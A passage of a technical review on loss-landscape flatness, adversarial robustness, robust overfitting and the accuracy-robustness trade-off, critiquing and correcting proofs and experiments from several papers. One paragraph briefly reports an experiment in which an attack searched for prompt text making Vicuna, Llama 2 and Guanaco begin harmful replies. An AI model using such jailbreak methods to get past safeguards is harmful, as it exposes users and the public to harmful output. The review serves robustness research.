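The derivation has a gap because a PAC-Bayes prior must be fixed before training, but Xu and Zhang give the prior the same variance as the noise and choose that variance using the trained weights and the curvature of the loss. A standard repair is to list possible variances before training and add a small penalty to the bound for choosing among them. The derivation also approximates the loss by its curvature, which may be inaccurate for large noise, and the square root is undefined if a layer's trace is negative.

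The experimental evidence is mainly learning curves. Xu and Zhang trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and found that the index rose with the robust loss and the generalization gap during overfitting. The pattern also held with two kinds of data augmentation and with a weight penalty. As in the earlier plots of sharpness, many quantities rise together in this phase, and the curves do not show whether the index would rank separately trained networks correctly. Xu and Zhang also define the generalization gap, in describing their experiments, as the difference between standard and robust error, which is not the quantity Kim and colleagues tried to predict.

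Kim and colleagues also used the index to control the learning rate, which raised the final robust accuracy from 46.35% to 52.98%. Rice and colleagues got about the same accuracy, 53.1%, by early stopping a similar network. The improvement shows that the index can help detect overfitting, but not that curvature causes it.

### Later versions and new measures

The version of the paper that Xu and Zhang published in 2026 replaces the index with a bound that changes during training. Its central quantity multiplies the curvature λ in each steep direction (no longer the constant in the earlier bound) by the variance σ² of the weights in that direction. When training has settled at a given learning rate, this product is

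$$\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta\,\gamma}{(1-\kappa)\left(2-\frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)}$$

where η is the learning rate, κ the momentum and γ the variance of the gradient noise, which arises because each update uses only a batch of images. Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the product at once. Xu and Zhang link this to the jump in robust accuracy just after the cut. The product then creeps up again as curvature and gradient noise increase, at the same time as test robustness declines.

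Their formula gives curvature a smaller role than their explanation suggests. After the first cut, the largest eigenvalues rose fourfold and the gradient noise about doubled. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, raising λ from 25 to 100 would increase the product by just 27%, while doubling γ would double it. Curvature matters much more near the limit at which training becomes unstable. The product also falls sharply at the second cut, around epoch 150, although robust test accuracy continues to decline, so the product's level cannot be used to compare stages with different learning rates.

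Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed another measure of curvature. They object to the trace because positive and negative curvature can cancel out. Two weights with curvatures of 5 and −5 have a trace of zero, although the loss is far from flat. Their measure therefore squares the diagonal entries of the Hessian before averaging them:

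$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} H_{kk}^2}$$

where p is the number of weights. In the example, it equals 5.

They used it to study activation functions, the non-linear functions applied inside a network. They varied the maximum second derivative, a measure of how sharply a function bends, in three families of smooth functions and trained networks by three adversarial methods. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this maximum was between about 4 and 10, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Hessian measure was lowest in the same range and rose on either side, as the flatness account predicts.

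The agreement is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. In the formula that Yu, Su and Zhu derive, the prediction error multiplies the effect of the activation's second derivative, so a network that fits poorly can have a larger Hessian for that reason alone. They trained each combination only once. The rescaling objection also still applies to the measure, since in the two-weight example it is 1 at (1, 1) and about 71 at (10, 0.1).

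## What flatness can guarantee (Walter and colleagues, 2026)

Correlations between flatness and robustness depend on which networks are compared, so they cannot show whether flatness should protect a network at all. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) looked for a proof in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They conclude that flatness provides local but not global robustness. It limits how fast the loss rises close to an image, but does not stop an attack from finding an error slightly further away. The claim that flatness does not guarantee global robustness is secure, because a simple change to the last layer can make a network almost perfectly flat without altering its predictions. The proof that flatness provides local robustness has two gaps.

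### Turning an attack into a weight change

For a linear score w·x, every change to the input has the same effect on the score as some change to the weights. For example, w = (3, 1) and x = (2, 0) give a score of 6. Adding (−0.2, −0.1) to the input lowers the score to 5.3, and so does changing the weights to (2.65, 1). If the loss is flat around the weights, this weight change barely raises it, so the adversarial change to the input cannot raise it much either.

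Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, put this in a general form. If w is a matrix of weights, φ the vector of features it multiplies and A any square matrix, then

$$w(\varphi + A\varphi) = (w + wA)\,\varphi$$

Any change to φ can be written as Aφ for some A. A 1% change in the features then corresponds to a change of at most 1% in the weights. The weight change is measured relative to the size of the weights, as in AWP and the measures of Stutz and colleagues. But A differs from image to image, so the argument applies to the loss on one image at a time.

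Petzka and colleagues used the identity to study ordinary generalization. Walter and colleagues apply it to attacks by splitting a deep network in two. The layers up to the last hidden layer turn the image x into features φ(x), and the last layer multiplies these by w and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the second part is linear, so they must also bound how far an attack can move the features. They assume that moving the image a distance δ moves the features at most Lδ, where L is a Lipschitz constant. If the features have length at least r, their relative change is at most Lδ/r.

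### Relative sharpness and confidence

The measure in the proof is relative sharpness, the squared norm of the last layer's weights times the trace of the Hessian for that layer. With cross-entropy loss and a single image, it has a closed form:

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\sum_i \varphi_i^2$$

where p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. The product of the two norms answers the simplest version of the rescaling objection, because enlarging the features and shrinking the weights by the same factor leaves κ unchanged. Xu and Zhang's Weight-Curvature Index is built from the same kind of product.

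The middle factor is largest when the network is undecided and goes to zero as the network becomes certain. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake is as flat as an equally confident correct answer.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, with a squared weight norm of 4 and a squared feature norm of 1. Its relative sharpness is 4 × (0.09 + 0.09) × 1 = 0.72. Multiplying the last layer by a constant multiplies both scores by that constant:

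| Factor | Squared weight norm | Probability of the correct class | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.988 | 0.385 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.99998 | 0.003 |

If the layer has no bias term, the class with the higher score stays the same for every possible image. The four networks therefore misclassify the same perturbed images, although the last is more than 200 times flatter than the second. Morosini and colleagues note a similar effect in linear models trained on separable data, where the Hessian approaches zero as the models become arbitrarily confident.

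Walter and colleagues treat larger factors as flattening the loss landscape and smaller ones as sharpening it. This fails for less confident predictions, as the first row shows. With two classes, enlarging the last layer lowers sharpness only once the probability exceeds about 0.92. A well-trained network probably exceeds that level on most images.

Relative sharpness also depends on an arbitrary choice in how the weights are stored. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes ‖w‖². If the two classes in the example have opposite weights, subtracting one class's weights from both doubles the sharpness to 1.44. Opazo shows that for any number of classes, setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention in statistics, gives on average twice the sharpness of weights that average zero across classes.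 The effect was small in five CIFAR-10 ResNets, where sharpness started 10 to 12% above its value for weights that average zero, and the gap shrank during training.

Walter and colleagues consider it enough to analyze the last layer because ReLU layers are piecewise linear. All the curvature arises in the loss and passes backwards through the network, so if the last layer's Hessian is zero, the Hessian for each earlier layer's weights is zero too. This reasoning does not cover transformers, because attention adds curvature. It also does not support their stronger claim that sharpness is greatest in the last layer, because each layer's weights can amplify the curvature as it passes back. In their plots for a wide residual network, relative sharpness is in the tens for the last layer and reaches the hundreds or more in earlier ones.

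### The loss bound and its radius

To bound the damage from an attack, Walter and colleagues expand the loss around the trained weights. With Δ for the relative change in the features,

$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \Delta\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w \ell\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2\kappa + \text{remainder}$$

They drop the slope term on the grounds that the network is at a minimum, bound the remainder and replace Δ with Lδ/r. For inputs of length at most one, this gives

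$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{\delta^3 L^6}{24r^3}\,km$$

where k is the number of classes and m the number of features. Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated rise ε and solving for δ gives a robustness radius, the distance within which no attack should raise the loss by more than ε.

A flatter network has a larger radius, but only up to a point. The second term does not contain κ and still grows with distance when the sharpness is zero. The radius therefore levels off at

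$$\delta_{\max} = \frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\varepsilon}{km}\right)^{1/3}$$

For example, if the loss on an image starts near zero, a rise of less than ε = 0.69 leaves the correct class with a probability above one half. With this ε, ten classes, 512 features and r = 1, the radius cannot exceed 0.15 if L = 1, or 0.0015 if L = 10. By this formula, even perfect flatness cannot compensate for features that change sharply with the image.

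Walter and colleagues present the bound to show how the quantities are related and do not expect it to be tight. Applying it would also require L, which is intractable to compute exactly for a deep network.

### Two gaps in the proof

Opazo shows that the published bound is invalid because it leaves out the slope term. At a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of single examples can be large and cancel out.

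In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples all have the input 1, but two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class 1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the increase the bound allows. Assuming that the loss on each example is separately at a minimum would not help, because the cross-entropy gradient on a single example is never exactly zero at finite weights.

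Omitting the slope term also matters in trained networks. In each of the five ResNets, Opazo changed the features of 2,048 test images in the direction that increases the loss fastest. For relative changes of up to 0.3%, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. At 0.1%, the slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. When the loss was allowed to rise by 0.1, a radius based on curvature alone was too large for 24% of the network-image pairs.

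The remainder contains a separate error. The weight change that stands in for the attack can have length Δ‖w‖, so the third-order term should grow with the cube of the weight norm. The proof omits the factor ‖w‖³ because it uses a direction of length one. Suppose the features are the input itself and the score of the correct class leads by 100(x₁ − x₂). At the input (0.8, 0.6), the lead is 20, and the loss, its slope and its curvature are all practically zero. Swapping the two coordinates moves the input by 0.28 and raises the loss to 20, but the published bound permits a rise of about 0.004.

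This error affects the formula for the maximum radius. With the missing factor restored, the radius at zero sharpness is inversely proportional to ‖w‖, so flattening a network by enlarging its last layer eventually shrinks the guarantee. The true safe distance does level off as the layer grows, but simply because it approaches the distance to the decision boundary, which scaling does not move.

Opazo also provides a valid bound. For any change d to the features,

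$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \|d\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the trained networks, this bound was typically only 4% above the actual rise for relative changes of 0.001%, but 38 times too high for changes of 1%. It does not include the curvature at the image. The constant D²/4 is a ceiling on the curvature at every point, so the guarantee comes from a gentle slope and similar weight vectors, and measuring the sharpness at the trained weights adds nothing to it.

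### Flat basins with sudden edges

Walter and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a wide residual network, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial examples. They multiplied the last layer by factors from 0.25 to 50 and followed the loss along the path of a very weak attack, 25 PGD steps with a total ℓ2 radius of 0.025. The original ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after this attack.

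Larger factors greatly reduced the rise in loss, as the theory predicts. With a factor of 0.5, the loss on a typical image rose steadily from the first step, whereas with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant and then rose sharply at what Walter and colleagues describe as the edge of a basin.

The basin ends at the decision boundary because of the form of the loss. When the factor is large, the loss is close to zero while the correct class leads, and grows in proportion to the factor once another class overtakes it. A larger factor makes the basin's floor flatter and its wall steeper, but does not make the basin wider.

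Images with lower sharpness in the unscaled network tended to have wider basins, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. This is some evidence that sharpness can indicate which images are vulnerable. However, images that the network classifies confidently usually lie further from the decision boundary, so confidence alone could produce the same pattern. The result also compares images within one network, so it does not show that a flatter network has wider basins.

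However, when Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained ResNet, using 50 steps and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, this much more robust network was slightly sharper than the ordinary one. The traces of the Hessian were similar, at 1.0 for the robust network and 0.6 for the ordinary one, but they report that the robust network's basins were about 20 times as wide. They attribute its slightly greater sharpness mainly to its lower confidence.

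Scaling can also make a network look robust when it is not. Under ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0%. Multiplying its last layer by 100 raised the measured robust accuracy to 93%, the same as its clean accuracy. But adversarial examples generated on the original network still fooled every scaled version 100% of the time.

Walter and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the lack of curvature, but PGD can follow a slope that has no curvature. A more likely cause is that the gradient on confidently classified images became too small for the computer to represent. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient is enough unless the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction.

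### Confident errors in flat regions

Walter and colleagues then measured relative sharpness at each step of a PGD attack with the usual radius of 8/255. In ordinary networks, sharpness rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept increasing. They call the flat region at the end of the path the "uncanny valley". *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, places the peak on CIFAR-10 at around the third of ten steps. On CIFAR-100, even the unperturbed images lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in flat ones.

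The closed form accounts for this path. The network starts out confident in the correct class on the clean image, is least certain at the decision boundary, and becomes confident in the wrong class with further steps. Walter and colleagues found the same rise and fall in four earlier layers of the wide residual network.

"Flat" here means that the loss has little curvature, even if its slope is steep. When a network is confidently wrong, cross-entropy rises almost linearly with the wrong class's lead. Each extra point of lead adds about one to the loss, which is the steepest this slope can be. Gradients nearly vanish only for confident correct predictions, although Walter and colleagues write that they nearly vanish for confident errors. A small weight change in the worst direction would raise the loss considerably, so a confident error would not be flat by the worst-case measure of Stutz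 and colleagues.

The 2024 version also examined wide residual networks adversarially trained with radii from 1/255 to 8/255. When the training radius was 6/255 or more, a 20-step attack with a radius of 12/255 left the images in sharp regions, and only a 50-step attack with a radius of 24/255 reached flat regions. That radius is three times the usual limit of 8/255, so attacks on networks trained this strongly are unlikely to reach the uncanny valley under the threat model that most studies of robust overfitting use.

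The closed form applies to any model that ends in a softmax, so Walter and colleagues also measured three language models with about seven billion parameters: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. The attack searched for prompt text that would make a model begin a harmful reply with a chosen phrase. For Vicuna, sharpness rose and then slowly fell. It fell less for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions on average. Walter and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would reach flat regions in these models too, but the experiment covered only 100 prompts and one kind of attack.

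In a preliminary test, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy, which suggests that sharpness could help detect attacks. During an attack, sharpness rises above its starting value and later falls below it. The prediction is already wrong when sharpness passes back through normal values, so an attacker who knew about the threshold could probably avoid detection by stopping there.

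### Which earlier findings survive

The scaling example refutes the general claim that a network at a flatter minimum must be more robust. It also shows a limit of the intuition behind the two papers on SAM, that tolerance of weight changes carries over to tolerance of image changes. The two kinds of change are interchangeable at the last layer, but low curvature at the trained weights applies only to small changes and does not limit the slope.

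Walter and colleagues do not refute the studies of adversarially trained networks, although their related-work section blurs the difference between those studies and their own. They write that Stutz and colleagues linked robustness to flatter regions of input space, but that study perturbed the weights. They also cite Wu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues for the claim that sharpness-aware training improves robustness even without adversarial examples. The claim is true of Wei and colleagues, but *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* perturbs the weights in addition to attacking the images. The 2024 version correctly described both studies as being about flatness in weight space.

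Wu and colleagues linked flatness to a smaller robust generalization gap, but this link does not imply that low curvature guarantees robustness. AWP's gains in accuracy under AutoAttack also do not depend on any theory of flatness.

The results of Walter and colleagues do not contradict the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found in 2021, because that correlation concerns the robust loss. Stutz and colleagues stated that flatness of the clean loss could not be expected to track robustness. Their average-case measure also uses large weight changes, while relative sharpness describes only infinitesimal ones.

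Greater confidence can make a network look much flatter by Walter and colleagues' measure and much sharper by Stutz and colleagues' measure, without changing its robust error. In the earlier example with two attacked images, the correct class led by one point on one image and trailed by one point on the other. Multiplying the scores by 10 reduces the curvature for a weight change of fixed relative size by a factor of about 43. But the average rise in loss under the random weight changes grows from 0.37 to 5.0, because those changes are large enough to carry images across the decision boundary.

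Walter and colleagues also state a lemma that scaling up the last layer sends a broad class of Hessian-based sharpness measures to zero. The lemma's condition on these measures is too loose as written, since it admits measures that grow with the weights even when the Hessian vanishes. The conclusion holds for any measure that multiplies a positive power of the Hessian's size by a power of the weights' size, because the Hessian shrinks exponentially while the weights grow only in proportion to the scaling factor. Such measures include the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue, so comparisons based on either need to account for the model's confidence.

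Theory for ordinary training leads to a similar requirement. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) examines networks with one input and one hidden layer. Flatness can ensure that these networks generalize when it is combined with low confidence, and the guarantee is tighter in regions where the predictions are less confident. Flatness alone is not enough, because some solutions that fit every training point are arbitrarily flat.

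## The complexity explanation of the accuracy trade-off, and how flatness relates to it

Besides robust overfitting, adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, lost about eight percentage points of clean accuracy. One explanation of this accuracy trade-off is that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the given data. Another, the complexity explanation, is that such classifiers exist but are more complex than the ones people train. *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher Rao Norm based Regularization* (2024) lists further candidates, including bias in the training algorithms and a shortage of data.

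None of these accounts was designed to explain robust overfitting, and none refers to the weight loss landscape. They are relevant to flatness only if flat minima are also, in some sense, simple.

### A trade-off in the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the classification problem later used in the theorem about SAM. In the original version, the robust feature x₁ equals the label y with probability p = 0.95, and each of the d weak features has mean ηy and variance 1.

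With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless. But the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, and its sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack hardly affects x₁, which is always 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every possible classifier. If the clean error is at most κ and the attack radius is at least 2η, then

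$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The limit arises because attacked inputs look exactly like rare clean ones. In 5% of clean inputs, x₁ contradicts the weak features and is wrong, so an accurate classifier must follow the weak features. In the other 95%, x₁ is right, but the attacker can reverse the weak features to create the same contradiction. A classifier with a clean error of 1% can follow x₁ on at most a fifth of the contradictory inputs, so it withstands the attack on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

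Neither more training data nor a larger network can remove this limit. Adversarial training is still useful because it leads a linear classifier to rely on x₁. For slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues show that a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy with ordinary training, and 95% on both with adversarial training.

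Their experiments on images show a similar conflict. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, much as data augmentation would. With more images, the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier also gave weight to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one did not.

These experiments show that real networks use fragile features, but they don't show that networks must use them. Nobody knows the equivalent of p for photographs. People seem to recognize objects both accurately and robustly, though Tsipras and colleagues point out that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using features that people ignore.

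### A trade-off in the classifiers

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, takes human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist. Earlier papers had proposed that learning them requires more data or more computation. Nakkiran examines the possibility that a robust classifier must itself be more complex, regardless of how it is learned.

In the main example, each of n features independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, such as the sign of the sum of the features.

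With 10,001 features, the sum averages about 200 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Random noise of up to 0.5 in each feature lowers the accuracy only to about 97.3%. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction changes the sum by about 5,000, far more than the 200 or so typically needed to flip its sign.

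A non-linear classifier can undo the attack by rounding each feature to the nearer of 1 and −1 before adding. A feature that started at 1 is still at least 0.5 after the attack, so rounding restores it exactly. The table compares the two classifiers when they use different numbers of features:

| Features used | Clean accuracy, both classifiers | Robust accuracy, plain sum | Robust accuracy, rounded sum |
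|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 101 | 58% | below 0.001% | 58% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | practically 0% | 97.7% |

For the plain sum, using more features raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. Nakkiran proves this kind of trade-off for every linear classifier whose weights are all 0 or 1. Rounding removes the trade-off, so it is not inherent in the data.

For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, the proof gives a much weaker limit, a robust accuracy of at most about 89%. The proof also contains a small arithmetic error. The average advantage per feature is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, not 0.01 as the paper states, so the theorem holds only for attack radii above 0.02.

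The additional complexity in this example is modest. A ReLU network can do the rounding with two hidden units per feature, using the function

$$2\max(0,\,x+\tfrac12) - 2\max(0,\,x-\tfrac12) - 1$$

The example therefore shows that linear classifiers can be too simple, but gives no reason to think that a ResNet is.

In Nakkiran's second example, the difference is exponential. The input contains a string of random bits z and one extra number that directly reveals the label g(z). An ordinary classifier reads off the extra number. A small attack can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to calculate g from the bits. If g is hard enough, this takes exponential time. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that g only has to be too hard for current networks to compute.

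The disagreement with Tsipras and colleagues depends on whether a permitted attack can make one class look like the other. In their problem, an attack can do this because the weak features of the two classes overlap. In Nakkiran's example with rounding, the original value of each feature can still be recovered from an attacked input. A bigger network can help only when the classes remain distinguishable under attack, as in Nakkiran's example.

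### Memorization and robust overfitting

In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) extend the complexity explanation to robust overfitting. They ask how a network can resist attacks on its training images and classify new images accurately, yet fail on new images that have been attacked.

They assume that the two classes are more than two attack radii apart, which they say holds for real image data, and that a network of moderate size can classify clean inputs. They then extend this network to memorize the training images, so that it gives a training image's label anywhere within the attack radius of that image and the ordinary classifier's answer everywhere else. The extended network has nearly perfect robust accuracy on the training set and good clean accuracy, but no added robustness on new images.

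For N training images with D input values each, the memorized regions require roughly ND additional parameters. A classifier that is robust on new images can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D. Li and Li suggest that adversarial training ends in memorization because memorizing takes far fewer parameters.

On CIFAR-10, ND is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which is fourteen times the number of parameters in a ResNet-18. Yet the ResNet-18 of Wu and colleagues resisted attacks on 84% of its training images. The theorem gives a sufficient size, so this result does not contradict it, but real networks evidently fit training images with fewer parameters than the construction uses.

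The exponential requirement is a worst case too, and nobody has shown that it applies to photographs. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data if the classes are well separated and the data and attack radius meet certain conditions. The network size required depends on how smooth the target function is.

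A second theorem by Li and Li describes how a two-layer convolutional network trains. Each input consists of several patches, one containing a signal that identifies the class and the others containing random noise. During training, the attacker can remove almost all of the signal but cannot change the noise. The network first learns enough of the signal to classify clean inputs. It then learns the signal more slowly, because the attack leaves so little of it, and instead memorizes the noise in each training example. Its robust training error goes to zero, while its robust test error is at least about one half.

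This theorem explains robust overfitting without relying on a shortage of capacity. The noise is perpendicular to the signal, so a linear classifier pointing along the signal would withstand every attack used in training. A simple robust classifier therefore exists, but training fails to find it. Li and Li's simulation is less informative because its attack radius equals the length of the signal. The attacker can erase the signal completely, and no classifier could then do better than chance on new inputs. The trained network reached 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy on test data.

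Li and Li's experiments with real images support a weaker claim, that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training. On MNIST, three small networks gave the same answer for every image after adversarial training, although ordinary training of such networks succeeded. Versions 12 and 16 times the original size reached robust training accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5%. For wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, a tenfold increase in width raised robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%. They report that the robust generalization gap stayed large at first and gradually narrowed in the largest networks.

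They also connect the gap to flatness, but of the input loss landscape rather than the weight loss landscape. Their bound depends on how steeply the loss changes around typical new images. Adversarial training flattens the loss around training images, but on CIFAR-10 the loss around test images became steeper as training continued. This could help explain why Kim and colleagues found larger gaps in networks with small input gradients on training images, since memorization would produce both the small gradients and the larger gaps.

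The bound itself is of little use for images. It multiplies the steepness by N^(−1/(D + 2)), which is about 0.996 for CIFAR-10, so having 50,000 training images instead of one tightens the bound by less than half a percent.

### Fewer classes, more robustness

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, report what looks like the opposite of Nakkiran's hypothesis. They adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to pick out one class, and varied how finely the training labels divided the remaining nine. They always tested whether an attack could move an image into or out of the chosen class. Over 20 random orderings of the classes, networks trained with fewer labels were more robust. Going from ten labels to six made little difference, but going to four or two made a large difference. In ordinary training, by contrast, finer labels slightly improved clean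 accuracy.

Qian and colleagues then combined ten such two-class networks into a classifier called ROBIN, which chooses the class whose network gives the highest score. With ResNet-18s, clean accuracy rose from 76.6% to 80.5%, and robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with radius 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 44.4%. With an ℓ2 attack, robust accuracy rose by two points, but clean accuracy fell by about the same amount.

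The two papers use "simple" in different senses. Nakkiran keeps the task fixed and limits the functions that can solve it, whereas Qian and colleagues simplify the task without changing the architecture. ROBIN as a whole has about ten times as many weights as the single network it outperforms, so its success does not show that less capacity is better.

Another of their results counts more directly against the complexity explanation. Under the ℓ∞ attack, a single ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 43.9%, less than a percentage point above the much smaller ResNet-18, although its clean accuracy was four points higher. Qian and colleagues conclude that size alone is usually not enough for robustness.

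### Trade-offs that remain with unlimited capacity

Two recent theorems derive a trade-off without limiting the size of the network or the amount of data. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, traces it to a lack of smoothness. For any classifier f that outputs class probabilities, with clean loss R and robust loss R_ε,

$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac16\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_1^2\Big]$$

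where the norm on the right adds up the changes in all the class probabilities. If a permitted attack typically moves a two-class prediction from 0.9 to 0.1, that sum is 1.6, so the clean and robust losses together must be at least 1.6²/6, or about 0.43.

The inequality produces a trade-off only when every accurate classifier's output changes abruptly near typical inputs, as in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues. In Nakkiran's example, the rounded sum gives the same output throughout the attack radius, so the right-hand side is zero and the classifier can be both accurate and robust. Bahmani's condition accounts for both examples, but whether it holds for photographs is as uncertain as the value of p.

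Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a case where greater complexity definitely cannot help. The model is a simplified transformer that learns each new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. In every task, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite means and the same covariance Σ. After rotation into the coordinates of the task, with mean μ, the best weights for a linear classifier on clean and on attacked inputs are

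$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ grows with the attack radius. No classifier of any kind, linear or not, does better at either task.

Suppose there are two features. One has mean 2 and variance 4, and the other has mean 0.5 and variance 0.0625. For an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.62, τ is 1:

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
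|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs | 0.5 and 8 | 98.7% | 50.9% |
| Best under attack | 0.4 and 0.47 | 90.0% | 79.1% |

The second feature is precise but easy to shift, so the clean classifier relies on it heavily and the robust one does not. Both classifiers have two weights, so they are equally complex. Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep transformer trained adversarially on unlimited tasks and examples still loses clean accuracy in this way. This drop in accuracy disappears only when all the directions that carry class information have the same variance, because the clean and robust weights are then proportional.

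Kumano also trained standard six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points, less than its standard deviation across five runs.

These theorems show that a trade-off can occur without limited capacity, but limited capacity may still be one of the causes in image networks, where the overlap between classes and the complexity of the best robust classifier are unknown.

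### Different facts to explain

The accuracy trade-off is the difference in clean accuracy between an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one, whereas the robust generalization gap is the difference between a single network's robust performance on training data and on test data. Either can occur without the other. In Kumano's problem with unlimited data, training and test performance are the same, but the adversarially trained network still has lower clean accuracy. In Li and Li's construction, the gap is large, but clean accuracy is as high as the original classifier's.

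In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust test error rose by eight points while clean error fell slightly. A cause that only lowers clean accuracy could not explain this result, and flatness by itself could not explain why even the best checkpoint had much lower clean accuracy than an ordinary network.

Flatness and complexity could still be connected through description length, generalization bounds or the local learning coefficient. The sources develop these ideas for networks in general, so applying them to the two accounts below is an inference, except where a source is named.

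### Description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber valued flat minima because they take fewer bits to describe. In the earlier one-weight example with loss ½hw², suppose the loss may rise by at most 0.005. The weight can then lie anywhere in an interval of width 0.2 if h = 1, but only 0.02 if h = 100. Specifying the weight to within the narrower interval takes log₂10, or about 3.3, more bits.

If a robust classifier has to be more complex than an ordinary one, it should take more bits to describe and therefore lie in a sharper minimum. Most comparisons using cross-entropy loss did find robust networks to be sharper. Robust networks that memorize their training images should take still more bits, which would fit the sharpening seen during robust overfitting. The complexity explanation and the flatness account could then both be about the number of bits a network needs, first to represent a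 robust function and then to memorize particular images.

This account has several problems. The rescaling objection applies in full. The number of parameters in a network can also differ widely from the number of bits needed to describe it. Nakkiran's rounding network needs thousands of hidden units, but it repeats the same two for each feature, so a short formula describes it. In squared-loss experiments, Feng and Paudice also found that robust networks were flatter than ordinary ones.

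A full description length must also include the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the training data. For 50,000 images, each additional 0.1 nats of average cross-entropy adds about 7,200 bits. A network that has learned little can take few bits to describe but many more to correct. This may be why the flattest networks in the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Stutz and colleagues were not the most robust.

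### Generalization bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, such as the one Wu and colleagues used, have separate terms for flatness and complexity. Flatness lowers the term for random weight noise. The other term measures complexity by the distance of the weights from the prior, which is not the kind of complexity Nakkiran means.

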